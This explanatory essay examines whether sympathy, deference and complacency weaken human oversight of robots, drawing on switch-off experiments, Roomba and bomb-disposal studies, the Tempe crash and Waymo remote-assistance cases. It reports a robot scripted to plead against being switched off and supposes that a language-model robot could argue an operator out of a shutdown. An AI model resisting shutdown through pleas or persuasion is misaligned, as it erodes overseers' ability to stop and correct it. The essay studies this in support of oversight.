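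They interpret the delay as a sign that people saw the robot as alive. It could equally come from gratitude to a helpful partner, or regret at losing a good one, since a clever robot's memory is worth more. The delay also includes any time people spent listening to the robot beg. Because the robot begged in every condition, the experiment can't show whether begging made a difference.

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, tested that with 85 people, nearly all of them students. Each person spent about ten minutes with Nao, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. In the social version of the conversation, which half of them had, Nao made jokes, shared preferences and claimed to have once eaten a pizza as big as itself. In the functional version,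 it just recorded each answer and moved on. The researchers told participants that the study was testing a new algorithm, but a hidden experimenter chose Nao's scripted replies.

At the end, the experimenter said over a loudspeaker, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." For about half the participants, Nao then cried out, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared that it would stay dark. Of the 43 people who heard this, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who didn't hear it. The objection raised the share who left Nao on by 28 percentage points (95% interval roughly 13 to 43). Whether the earlier conversation had been social or functional made no significant difference to the choice.

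The objection also slowed the people who did switch Nao off. On average they waited 10.0 seconds after it finished speaking, compared with 4.7 seconds when it had said nothing, and nearly all of the difference came from one group.

| Earlier conversation | Robot objected | Robot stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| Social | 6.2 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| Functional | 14.4 seconds | 4.3 seconds |

People waited longest to switch off the robot that had been impersonal, not the one that had joked with them, so sympathy doesn't explain the delay. Neither does liking, because people who liked the robot more felt more stress afterwards but didn't hesitate for longer, and people liked the social robot more. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that an emotional outburst from a machine that had shown no emotion left people trying to make sense of it. That fits the evidence that people see more of a mind in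 unpredictable machines. It also fits the finding that the objection delayed only people who were keen on technology, who may have waited to see what Nao would do next. The experiment didn't test either explanation.

The 14.4-second average is only a rough guide, because the group averages imply that it comes from about 14 people, and its standard deviation was 15.4 seconds. Waiting times can't be negative, so a spread that wide means that a few people waited a very long time and pulled the average up. The times also leave out the 13 people who never tried to switch Nao off. They were the people most affected by its plea, and the times can't show whether sympathy moved them.

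Horstmann and colleagues asked all 14 people who left the robot Nao on for their reasons, including the one who had not heard it object to being switched off. Eight felt sorry for it, six didn't want to act against its will, three said they had had a free choice, two were curious whether it would carry on interacting, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised. Some people gave more than one reason. Leaving the robot on doesn't show whether someone felt sorry for it or didn't want to act against its will, and Nao's plea could have prompted either, because it contained both a fear and a request. Comparing a robot that says it is frightened but asks for nothing with one that calmly asks to stay on would help to separate the two motives.

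Participants also lost nothing by doing what Nao wanted and leaving it on, and nobody had said that it needed to be off. Some people may not have realised that they had a choice. The experimenter's sentence got an average rating of 2.9, with a wide spread, on a scale from 1 (a request to switch Nao off) to 5 (a free choice). Those who heard an instruction may have switched Nao off to please the experimenter, so more people than the 13 may have wanted to leave it on. Bartneck and colleagues plainly told participants to switch the robot off, and nobody refused, even though the robot begged and would lose its memory. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a firm comparison, but they suggest that a clear order can outweigh a robot's plea.

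Horstmann and colleagues didn't include a control condition without a body either. Based on the media equation, a laptop that said it was afraid of the dark might also have kept 13 people from closing its lid. The result therefore shows that an objection can keep some people from switching a robot off, but not that a body makes objections more persuasive.

### Reasons for hesitating

Many of these studies treat hesitation as a sign of feeling for the robot. Riddoch and Cross (2021), in *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, asked people what they had been thinking. Participants in Glasgow spent about ten minutes with the robot Pepper, which performed tai chi, pretended to play the saxophone and helped with a shopping list. An experimenter then gave them safety goggles and a mallet, said the robot was shatterproof and told them to hit it hard on the head. The experimenter stopped them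 as soon as they stood up.

The researchers analysed interviews with 65 people aged 18 to 83, a much broader sample than the usual student samples. Some had hesitated because Pepper seemed like a social being. Others had worried about the cost of the robot, doubted that they were really supposed to use the mallet, or needed a moment to take in the instruction. Interviewees also mentioned authority. Measuring only how long people hesitated would not have distinguished these reasons.

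Sympathy probably accounts for some of the hesitation. Riddoch and Cross cite an experiment in which people who scored higher on empathic concern took longer to hit a robotic bug. But people who hesitate may still go ahead. Horstmann and colleagues describe a study in which everyone told to destroy a small robot with a hammer did so, most of them giggling or laughing. For an operator, how long she hesitates matters less than whether she switches the machine off in time, which depends on how quickly it can do damage.

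In both switch-off experiments, a hidden person chose what the robot said, and the robots could do little more than plead. A robot running on a language model could ask why someone wanted to switch it off and respond to the answer. It might say that it had two rooms left to clean, appealing to the operator's judgement as well as her pity.

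## Observations and surveys of robots in use

The participants in the switch-off experiments knew their robots for about ten minutes. People who own a robot vacuum or defuse bombs with a robot may use the same machine for months and learn where it fails. Researchers who study these people can't change the robot or its limits, so they can rarely tell what causes a reaction. But they can find out whether people grow attached or hostile to robots outside staged encounters.

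### Household vacuums

The Roomba is a disc-shaped robot vacuum that has no face and communicates in beeps. For *My Roomba Is Rambo*, Sung, Guo and colleagues (2007) read 760 messages on an online forum for Roomba owners. They then interviewed 30 of the owners whose messages expressed a strong bond with the robot, 18 by telephone and 12 by email. Twenty-one of the 30 had named their Roomba, and three listed it as a family member when the researchers asked who lived in the household.

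Roombas got stuck under chairs and trapped in bathrooms, and their owners had to rescue them. The owners often said they worried about the robot or felt sorry for it, rather than complaining about the extra work. They felt this way with no researcher present.

Most owners also changed their homes to help the robot, for example by raising cables off the floor or moving furniture. One threw away a shaggy rug that kept clogging the brushes, and another bought a new refrigerator with enough space underneath for the robot. Some described picking things up off the floor as a token of appreciation for the robot's hard work, or as the least they could do. This resembles the moral credit that people give to hard-working humans, though experimenters have not yet tested whether people give it to robots. But a tidy floor also keeps the robot from jamming on things like socks, so owners had a practical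 reason to tidy whether or not they felt grateful.

Some owners saw their Roomba's repeated faults, such as bumping into the same wall or always missing the same spot, as part of its personality. One man called one of his Roombas crazy and the other refined, though he knew they ran much the same software. The robot's semi-random path probably encouraged this by making its movements harder to predict, though missing the same spot every time is predictable.

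An owner who thinks of a missed spot as a quirk may stop seeing it as a fault. One woman kept replacing her early Roombas as they broke down. Yet the owners were fond of their robots and maintained them more carefully than many people maintain an ordinary vacuum cleaner. Almost all of them regularly opened the robot up and cleaned its brushes and motors, because dust on the sensors made it drive in circles.

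The researchers had picked these owners for their enthusiasm, so the interviews can't show how common such behaviour is. *Housewives or Technophiles?*, a later survey of 379 owners by Sung, Grinter and colleagues, gives a better idea. More than 90% of its respondents came through the classified-advertising site Craigslist, and most could claim a $5 gift card for taking part.

| What owners did | Forum enthusiasts (30) | Surveyed owners (379) |
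|---|---|---|
| Changed their home for the robot | 27 (90%) | 180 (48%) |
| Named it | 21 (70%) | 87 (23%) |
| Saw a personality in it | 18 (60%) | 44 (12%) |
| Gave it a gender | 16 (53%) | 135 (36%) |

Most owners in the survey did not treat the robot as a character, though nearly half rearranged their homes for it. These figures may be too high for owners in general, because people who had given up on their Roomba had little reason to answer. About 79% of respondents had also owned one for a year or less, so some who named theirs may have stopped using the name once the novelty wore off.

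Talking to a Roomba and seeing a personality in it seem to go together in a minority of owners. Sung and colleagues report no statistical relationship between the two, but their counts imply a strong one. Of the 42 people who talked to their Roomba, 18 (43%) saw a personality in it, compared with 26 (8%) of the other 337.

The survey also suggests that owners who are fond of their Roomba are more satisfied with it, but that how well it cleans matters more. On a seven-point scale of satisfaction, people who had named their Roomba gave it 4.99 and the others gave it 4.57. The gap was more than three times as large between those who rarely had to vacuum again by hand (5.13) and those who always had to (3.63).

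Unlike those two studies, one by Jodi Forlizzi of Carnegie Mellon University compared the robot with another device. She gave six Pennsylvania families either a Roomba or a handheld stick vacuum that cleaned about as well. The families kept diaries, took photographs and checked in with the researchers over a year. According to the US National Science Foundation article *Helpful Robot Alters Family Life*, the Roomba got more men and younger people involved in cleaning, and some families kept clutter off the floor for it. The stick vacuum did not change anyone's routine. One woman said she had named her Roomba Manuel because it had a personality, and that "doing the work of a person" might be part of the reason.

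Her remark is the closest the vacuum studies come to linking a human chore with a human response. It is one person's guess about her own motives, and she also said that the robot seemed a little intelligent. Both vacuums had bodies and did the same chore, so neither the body nor the chore can explain why the families responded differently. The Roomba's ability to move by itself is a better explanation, though with six families the difference could also come from differences among the people.

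One of the forum enthusiasts, who lived alone, owned a Roomba and a mopping robot from the same company. He felt closer to the Roomba because it worked in the rooms where he spent his time, while the mopping robot mostly cleaned the kitchen and bathroom. If that is typical, an operator who shares a corridor with a cleaning robot will grow fonder of it than one who only reads its log.

### Bomb-disposal robots

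Being too fond of a robot is riskier in bomb disposal than in housecleaning, because a technician might send a person to the bomb instead. For *The Quiet Professional*, Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 current and former US military personnel trained to dispose of explosives. She recruited them through social networking sites and military contacts, and asked each about their training, their robots and what happened when a robot was in danger.

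All of the personnel defined a robot as a tool, a machine or a mechanical system, but many also named theirs. One army sergeant called his Elly and coaxed it with endearments while it pulled explosives apart. Another team slept in its truck five or six nights a week with the robot in the aisle, and the youngest member named it Danielle so that he would "have a woman to cuddle with". That fits the theory that lonely people are more inclined to anthropomorphise, although the sergeant who told the story said the names were mainly a joke to keep up morale. Carpenter adds in *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield* (Armstrong) that some personnel said they had held a funeral for a destroyed robot.

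The technicians didn't talk this way about their other everyday equipment. A navy senior chief said a robot isn't like a hammer or a wrench, because it moves "seemingly on its own" and does things people don't want to do. He said affection grew as a robot did more of the work that could have killed him. This is the best field evidence that people can grow fond of a machine because it shares a human duty. But a robot that has done many dangerous jobs has also been with the team for a long time, and Carpenter found that people were more likely to name robots they had spent more time with.

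The operators said this attachment did not change their decisions, and Carpenter concludes that danger to the robot "was reported to not affect operator decision-making". The sergeant with Elly gave the least clear answer, "yes and no". He said he would always risk a robot before a person, but each robot had its own quirks, and if he lost one he had used for four months he would have to learn to handle another. He could want to protect a familiar tool for that reason without feeling any sympathy for it. The senior chief also had mixed feelings. When a robot blew up, he was angry at losing it, partly because he was now one step closer to having to leave the truck himself. He was also a little melancholy, and glad that it was the robot and not one of the operators.

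The technicians' answers are reassuring only about an easy choice. If the alternative to losing a robot is sending a colleague in a bomb suit, only extraordinary attachment would change the decision. Attachment could have more influence in a closer case, such as whether to risk the robot to save an empty building or avoid an hour's delay. People who pride themselves on their judgement may also not notice that affection swayed it, or may be reluctant to admit it. The sample was also small. Even if Carpenter had chosen the 23 technicians at random and none had ever hesitated, as many as one in eight of all technicians might still hesitate.

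Carpenter is less reassured than her participants. Armstrong quotes her as saying that if you feel attached to something, "it will affect your decision-making", but her interviews don't show this effect. In her dissertation she is more cautious, writing that she has less information on this question and calling for further research.

The interviews are more informative about trust. Robots lost radio contact, ran out of battery, got tangled in the cable for setting off a charge, and sometimes spun in circles for no reason anyone could find. One soldier said that if his team felt anything towards the robot, it was usually anger and frustration. An air force sergeant had little confidence in the one he used. Yet the technicians agreed that a robot should go in place of a person whenever possible. They relied heavily on machines they only partly trusted, and they were right to, because the robots'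 failures were less serious than a person's death.

These frequent failures also taught operators in detail what the robot could and couldn't do. An experienced marine stressed that an operator who doesn't know a robot's limits is in trouble. The sergeant who called his robot Elly could also describe its faults. So people can be fond of a robot without overtrusting it, at least when they drive it themselves and see it fail.

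The comparison with other operators is limited because these robots worked largely by remote control, which left little robot judgement for anyone to defer to. Several technicians described the robot as an extension of themselves, and some said they could tell who was at the controls by how it moved. A person who feels sorry for such a robot may be reluctant to send it in. The supervisor of a self-steering cleaning robot would make the opposite mistake, leaving it running when it should be stopped.

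### Delivery robots and Marty

Passers-by are not responsible for the robots they meet on the pavement and usually don't benefit from them. Uber Eats began using delivery robots in Philadelphia in March 2026. *Why a pink potato-like robot is wheeling around Philadelphia* (Byrne, 2026) reports that within weeks, someone had kicked one over at around midnight, and someone had sat on another and written "DESTROY ME PLZ" on it. Philip Dames, an engineer at the city's Temple University, said that reactions varied widely, but most people paid the robots little attention.

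The attacks are real, but their rate is unknown without a count of the robots' trips. Press coverage will make hostility look more common than it is, because uneventful deliveries don't make the news. Cuffe (2026), in *Philly delivery robots expand to Grubhub and Wonder*, reports that despite vandalism, protests and questions about pavement safety, the robots were about to carry orders for two more companies.

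People who obstruct a robot may have nothing against the robot itself. Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor, had blocked Uber Eats robots in Philadelphia for months before police arrested her for disorderly conduct in October. She told reporters that she was protesting the loss of work for human couriers and would do it again, according to PhillyVoice's *A retired Penn professor has been blocking Uber Eats robots for months* (2026). Her objection would apply equally to a fast, reliable and charming robot, so a researcher would be wrong to count her as someone who distrusts robots or lacks sympathy for them.

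Sympathy for a delivery robot can be just as hard to interpret. In September, viral videos showed a woman standing in front of one in the city centre and labelled her a "robophobe". Several commenters were shocked that anyone would hold up life-saving medicine, but Dooling (2026) points out in *No, Uber robots are not delivering medicine* that the robots don't carry any. The commenters seem to have sided with the robot because they were worried about a patient who did not exist. Similarly, far more students in the Harvard dormitories opened the door when the robot appeared to be delivering cookies. In both cases people responded to what they thought the robot was for. However, a handful of comments under a video can't show what the public thinks.

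The same kind of robot had a quieter start in Arlington, Virginia, where robots from the company Avride began carrying Uber Eats orders in June. About a week later, *Arlington's new delivery robots prompt mix of curiosity, annoyance from locals* (Egitto, 2026) found that they had mostly attracted curious glances and photographs. This does not show that Arlington is friendlier to robots than Philadelphia, where the robots had been on the streets for months by the time Marvin was arrested. Curiosity about a new machine may well turn to annoyance after many encounters.

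In Philadelphia, the artist Madison Polidoro has tried to improve relations between people and delivery robots with a friendlier robot called Orifice the Awebot. It is pink, with blond hair, blue eyes and a lolling tongue. An Uber Eats robot that met it on the pavement steered around it. Nobody has tested whether people treat delivery robots better after meeting Orifice. A face might discourage passers-by from kicking a robot, but it wouldn't address Marvin's complaint about jobs.

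Marty, a tall grey robot with large googly eyes, patrols the aisles of American supermarkets looking for spills. Many customers disliked it and complained that it was creepy or in the way. These complaints are anecdotes, since customers who didn't mind Marty had no reason to say so, but they show that eyes and a menial job are not enough to make a robot popular.

Marty and the delivery robots take up room and move slowly where people are trying to get past, a limit that gets less attention in the laboratory. The owner of a slow vacuum can leave the room and gets a clean floor in return, while a shopper behind a slow robot has to wait. Whether people are patient or irritable with a slow robot could plausibly depend on whether they benefit from its work.

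### Driverless cars

A driverless car that keeps to the speed limit obeys a rule that many drivers around it break. Those drivers might find the car considerate, or they might resent having to follow it. To find out, researchers could run a marked driverless car and an ordinary car at the same speed, then compare how closely people follow each one and how often they overtake it. If people treated both cars the same way, they would be reacting to the speed rather than to the car being driverless.

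Crash records help show how much trust driverless cars deserve, though they don't measure how much people trust them. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. If that is right, a passenger who expects a Waymo to be safer than a taxi with a human driver is not overtrusting it, at least when it comes to injuries on the roads it usually drives.

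A robot's good average performance is weaker evidence of how it will behave in unusual situations than in ordinary ones. Someone who has watched a driverless car obey traffic laws for months has learned a lot about how it handles ordinary rules, but much less about how it would handle a rule the police have just improvised, such as a roadblock.

People who ride in a driverless taxi are relying on it, but they don't necessarily feel any bond with the car, or even trust it more than a human driver. They may prefer the price or the privacy. Their riding also doesn't show anything about the cyclists and pedestrians around the car, who never chose to use it.

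### Robots run by language models

Unlike the vacuums and bomb-disposal robots in these studies, a robot run by a large language model can hold a conversation, and people may bring to it expectations they formed using chatbots. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) shows why those expectations could mislead them. Researchers at the company Andon Labs tested how well language models could do the high-level reasoning for a robot, leaving aside the fine control of its movements. The best models scored 40%, while humans averaged 95%. The models had most trouble with planning several steps through a space and with understanding social situations, and models with extra training in reasoning about the physical world did no better.

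These scores are from October 2025 and are too old to describe current models. The problem for calibration remains, because a model that reasons well about a tax form may still plan a poor route through a kitchen. The scores also measure only the robots, so a robot that fails six tasks in ten would get the same score whether its operator grew fond of it or soon stopped using it.

### Where people say they accept robots

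Opinion surveys can reach people who don't own a robot. *People are warming up to robots at work* (Hale, 2026) reports that support for workplace robots is growing, but that most people don't want a robot to care for them. It also found that confidence and trust remain low for jobs that call for empathy, and that support varied with age and region.

Survey answers about robots depend a good deal on what people imagine the robot doing. A hospital robot might wash patients or carry dirty linen to the basement. A question about being cared for by a robot brings washing to mind, and someone who answers no may not object to a robot that carries linen. The word "robot" also doesn't specify whether the machine is slow, gets stuck or has a face, so a general question about acceptance can't show whether these traits make people more or less willing to have it around.

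Opinions may also predict behaviour poorly, as trust ratings do in research on automation. Many of the bomb-disposal technicians would have rated their robots as unreliable but still sent them out. A more useful survey would describe a specific robot doing a specific job, vary its speed and how often it gets stuck, and ask respondents what they would do if they found it stuck.

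## Whether these responses weaken human oversight

An operator who finds the cleaning robot stuck can free it, leave it running or switch it off. Feeling sorry for the robot or believing that it knows best matters for safety only if it changes which of these she does. Either could make her leave a faulty robot running.

### A model of the decision to stop

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that stopping the robot costs 20 in lost time, and that an uncorrected fault costs 2,000, perhaps because the robot leaks water into the floor below. The operator should stop the robot when the probability of a fault exceeds 20 ÷ 2,000, or 1%. If sympathy makes a stop feel as though it costs an extra 60, her threshold rises to 80 ÷ 2,000, or 4%. She may then correctly believe that there is a 3% chance of a leak and still leave the robot running, although the expected damage is 60 and a stop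 costs only 20.

Deference would leave her threshold at 1% but lower her estimate of the probability. If she assumes the robot would have stopped itself if anything were wrong, she may treat a 3% chance as 0.75%. An operator who always underestimates the probability by a factor of four would behave just like the sympathetic one, since neither would step in until the true probability passed 4%. They would behave differently only if the cost of a stop changed.

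| Actual cost of a stop | Correct threshold | True probability at which the sympathetic operator stops the robot | True probability at which the deferential operator stops the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% | 3.1% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 1% | 4% | 4% |
| 200 | 10% | 13% | 40% |

An easy way to pause the robot would barely help the sympathetic operator, because what deters her is mostly her own reluctance. It would help the deferential operator much more. These results depend on assuming that sympathy adds a fixed amount of reluctance and that deference reduces the probability by a fixed factor. Nobody appears to have measured either effect in people who supervise robots for a living.

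### Noticing

Both operators in this model watch the robot, but in practice operators often stop watching. The usual explanation is automation complacency, which has nothing to do with bodies or feelings. It is poor monitoring of an automated system, typically one that seldom fails. Automation bias is the related habit of acting on a machine's output without checking it.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on both in 2010. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), they found the problem in experts as well as novices, and it is hard to correct through training or instruction. Their explanation, as summarised in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), is that people pay less attention to whatever the automation is handling. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes a trade-off called the lumberjack analogy (the taller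 the tree, the harder it falls). As automation increases, routine work improves, but people get worse at monitoring the system and reacting when it fails.

Sympathy should be more of a danger to oversight when a robot fails often, and complacency when it rarely fails. If the cleaning robot gets 90% of rooms right, its operator sees about one bad room per ten-room shift, so she has a reason to keep checking, but also many chances to feel sorry for it. If it gets 99.9% right, she sees a bad room about once in a hundred shifts. She has little reason to pity it, but she will probably stop checking.

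Most of the evidence on noticing faults in embodied agents comes from cars. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) describes earlier driving-simulator research by Merat and colleagues, in which drivers with the automation on responded to critical events much later than people driving manually, even with an audible warning to take over. As automation increased, drivers also looked less at the road ahead and grew more tired. The people in the simulators were not trained operators, but a fatal crash in 2018 suggests that trained operators on public roads have the same problem.

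On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software's label for her changed between vehicle, bicycle and other. Each time it changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path.

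The operator was streaming a video on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer away with 0.02 seconds left. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It named her failure to monitor the car and the road as the probable cause, and called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It also blamed Uber for doing too little about complacency. Five months earlier, the company had begun putting one operator in each test car instead of two.

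The NTSB had no direct measure of how much the operator trusted the car. But earlier in the trip she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight, which nobody could safely do while steering by hand, so she was clearly relying on it. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. The investigators ruled out inexperience and ignorance of the system as factors, which fits Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that experts also become complacent about automation.

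The NTSB did not identify sympathy as a cause. The operator wasn't looking at the road, so reluctance to stop the car can hardly explain her late reaction. The crash also doesn't show that the car's body made her less attentive. Researchers have found the same complacency in air traffic control and in simulated factory monitoring. A body evidently doesn't prevent complacency, but no comparison here shows that it makes complacency worse.

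### Judging

Most of the evidence that people defer to robots comes from experiments such as the staged fire, whose participants had no training and no responsibility for the robot. Driverless taxis now provide some evidence about people who are paid to judge what a machine should do. When a taxi can't interpret a situation, it can contact a remote assistant, a person in an office who answers questions or gives guidance but usually doesn't drive.

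In January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils in Austin, Texas. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, but the agent answered "No" and the car drove past. Nobody was hurt.

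The human agent made an error of judgement but probably wasn't deferring to the car, which had stopped correctly and then acted on the agent's mistake. Four human drivers had already passed the bus when the agent answered, and the agent may have concluded from this that the bus wasn't signalling. If so, the agent was following a crowd, as most people did in the simulated evacuations. This is speculation, and the NTSB has not yet determined a cause.

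Similar violations continued. *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the US road-safety regulator opened a new investigation into 2,895 Waymo cars in November 2026. Most of the incidents it is examining happened after Waymo said it had finished updating the software to prevent them. The January incident involved a remote agent, but it isn't clear how many of the others did, so the main problem may be the software rather than the supervision.

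Seven American companies told Senator Edward J. Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. The office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on this. A slow connection, which the office raises as a possible cause, seems unlikely to be to blame, because Waymo reports an average delay of 150 milliseconds for its American staff and the bus still had its stop arms out when the car drove on. The more worrying possibility is that the agent expected the car to reject a bad answer, while the car's software treated the agent's answer as correct.

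Neither the NTSB's account nor the Senate report mentions sympathy for the cars, though neither was designed to look for it. A remote agent who sees a car through its cameras for a few seconds has little time to become attached to it.

Home humanoids may be different. When the company 1X began taking orders for its humanoid Neo in 2025, it planned to have remote staff guide the robot through chores it hadn't learned. Being in the same room as the robot, the owner might grow attached to it, and might also assume that the remote worker would catch any fault. This is a guess, because no public record of supervision failures in homes is comparable to the NTSB's investigations of cars.

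### Intervening

Evidence that sympathy gets in the way of stopping a robot comes from laypeople in laboratories. When Nao begged to be left on, some people left it on and others took about five seconds longer to switch it off. The bomb-disposal technicians denied that attachment affected their decisions, but nobody has tested whether trained operators hesitate in the same way.

A slow cleaning robot might scuff a skirting board in five seconds. The car in Tempe was travelling at about 44 miles an hour and in that time would have covered about 320 feet, nearly its whole distance from the pedestrian when its sensors first detected her.

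An operator may be slow to intervene without feeling any sympathy for the robot. A bonus for finishing the list of rooms, or a long form to fill in after every stop, could add the same 60 to the cost she feels. A manager who knew only that she never stopped the robot when the risk was below 4% couldn't tell whether the reason was sympathy, the bonus or the form.

### Reporting

An operator who feels protective of a robot might keep quiet about its faults. The closest evidence is the research on imagined customers and a slow-learning robot cashier, but no comparable study covers people whose job includes reporting faults.

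In real deployments, reporting has failed for more ordinary reasons. Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely reviewed the recordings. Regular checks could have revealed that operators were using their phones. After the crash, the operator said that she had been using the car's tablet moments before the impact, but its records showed that she hadn't. Operators' accounts of their own attention are therefore weak evidence of how well they were watching.

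Reporting is easier after an obvious accident. When a Waymo car hit a pupil in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, a remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. A car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone is easier to miss. The Austin school district documented 19 such incidents in one school year, and the bus in the January incident had exterior cameras.

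All seven companies refused to tell the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey how often their remote staff step in. Even that number would be ambiguous, because few interventions could mean either that the cars rarely need help or that the staff miss the times when they do. Outsiders would also need to know how many faults occurred and how many the staff caught.

### Needless stops and justified trust

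Operators can also stop a robot too often, either because they distrust it and overestimate the chance of a fault or because they dislike it and enjoy switching it off. If that enjoyment is worth 15 to an operator, a stop that costs 20 feels as though it costs 5, and she will stop the robot at a 0.25% chance of a fault instead of 1%. At a 0.5% chance, she would spend 20 to avoid an expected loss of 10. Passers-by who block delivery robots cause similar losses. On a road, a needless stop can also be dangerous, because a car that halts in a moving lane may cause a crash.

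Trying too hard to avoid needless stops is also dangerous. Uber's engineers expected false alarms, so they designed the test car to wait one second when it detected an emergency that required hard braking. The delay gave a false alarm time to clear and the operator time to take over. In Tempe, the software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. The operator was still looking at her phone for part of that second.

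Another objection to worrying about overtrust is that some machines deserve a lot of trust. Waymo's cars have a better injury record than human drivers, and an operator who constantly overruled a machine that performs better than she does would cause more harm than she prevented. Suppose a car is right 99% of the time about whether a bus is signalling, a remote agent is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the car is right about 84% of the time.

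But the car shouldn't always act on its software's output. If the software indicates that the bus isn't signalling and the agent thinks it is, the software still has a 16% chance of being wrong. That is far above the 1% threshold, so the car should wait, even though the agent is probably mistaken. If stopping were much more dangerous, with a harm of 500, the threshold would be 25% and the car should keep going. An operator can trust a machine more than herself and still be right to stop it, as long as stopping does little harm compared with the harm it might prevent.

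*Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt et al., 2026) summarises a panel at the SAE World Congress, a conference for vehicle engineers. The panel thought that robots earn trust through reliable performance and through "physicality and body language", such as where a car positions itself in its lane, and can quickly lose it by surprising people. This was expert opinion, not an experimental result. Readable movement helps a pedestrian predict where a car is about to go, but she can't tell from it whether the car's software has detected her.

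The panel also argued that obeying traffic rules is not always safest. A car may need to cross a double yellow line to avoid a hazard, or briefly exceed a very low speed limit in a car park so that it doesn't obstruct others. An operator who treats every broken rule as a fault would stop the car needlessly in these cases.

### What EU law requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act, as currently published by the European Commission, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, spot anomalies, override its output and stop it safely with a stop button or similar control. They must also be able "to remain aware" that they may rely on its output automatically, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

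Making operators aware of automation bias may not help much if training does little to reduce it. The article's wording also suits software that recommends decisions better than it suits a moving machine. The operator in Tempe, for example, was watching a video rather than accepting the car's advice uncritically. The article also doesn't mention sympathy, which could keep an operator from pressing a robot's stop button.

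Article 14 requires at least two people to confirm certain biometric identifications before anyone acts on them, with some exceptions for police and border control. It has no such requirement for robots, so it would not prevent a company from replacing two operators with one, as Uber did.

Testing whether a company complies is also difficult. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) interprets automation bias as overtrust in AI outputs, but the legal article refers to relying on them. Because trust and reliance can differ, a survey showing that operators trust the machine to a sensible degree would not show that they check its work.

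These duties don't apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as some biometric systems. Those systems were originally due to comply by August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, the duties will apply from 2 August 2028. Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

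Even then, Article 14 won't apply directly to most robots. Robots generally count as machinery, which the European Union moved to a part of the Act where most high-risk duties no longer apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's separate Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. That regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French body concerned with workplace risks. EUROGIP notes that much will depend on what the Commission writes.

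The new requirements will cover only high-risk AI, which includes many systems that protect people from machines. Software that stops the cleaning robot from hitting someone could qualify. Software that plans an efficient route would not count as a safety component unless its failure could endanger people or property. The operator's robot might therefore have to meet oversight requirements for avoiding her feet, but not for cleaning the rooms well.

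## Methods for calibrating operators

Suppose a manager gives a cleaning robot a name and a friendly voice, and its operator starts stopping it less often. She may have become worse at spotting faults, or she may spot them as well as before but need stronger evidence before she stops the robot. Showing her what faults look like would help if she is missing them, but not if she sees them and hesitates.

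### Measuring discernment and readiness to stop

Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. It assumes that every run of the robot gives the operator some evidence of a fault, and that faulty runs give more of it on average. Some normal runs look suspicious and some faulty ones look fine, so she has to choose a cut-off, the level of evidence at which she steps in. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the average faulty run and the average normal run, in standard deviations. A higher d′ means she is better at telling them apart. The criterion, c, is the position of her cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages. A positive c means she is reluctant to step in.

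Calculating either number requires a record of which runs were faulty. Real faults are a poor source, because a fault that everyone missed never reaches the log. Researchers can plant faults instead, for example by secretly setting the robot to skip the rugs on some runs. They then count H, the share of faulty runs that the operator stops, and F, the share of normal runs that she stops:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

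c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. It gives 0 for 50%, 0.52 for 70% and −1.28 for 10%. The shares in this example are invented.

| | Plain robot | Appealing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs stopped (H) | 70% | 50% |
| Normal runs stopped (F) | 10% | 4% |
| d′ | 1.81 | 1.75 |
| c | 0.38 | 0.88 |

The operator distinguishes faulty runs from normal ones almost equally well with both robots, but she is much less willing to stop the appealing one. A manager who tracked only her overall accuracy would miss this and conclude that the appealing robot's friendly voice had helped. If 100 of 1,000 runs are faulty, she makes the right decision on 880 runs with the plain robot and 914 with the appealing one. Her accuracy is higher with the appealing robot because she interrupts fewer normal runs, but she also misses 50 faults instead of 30.

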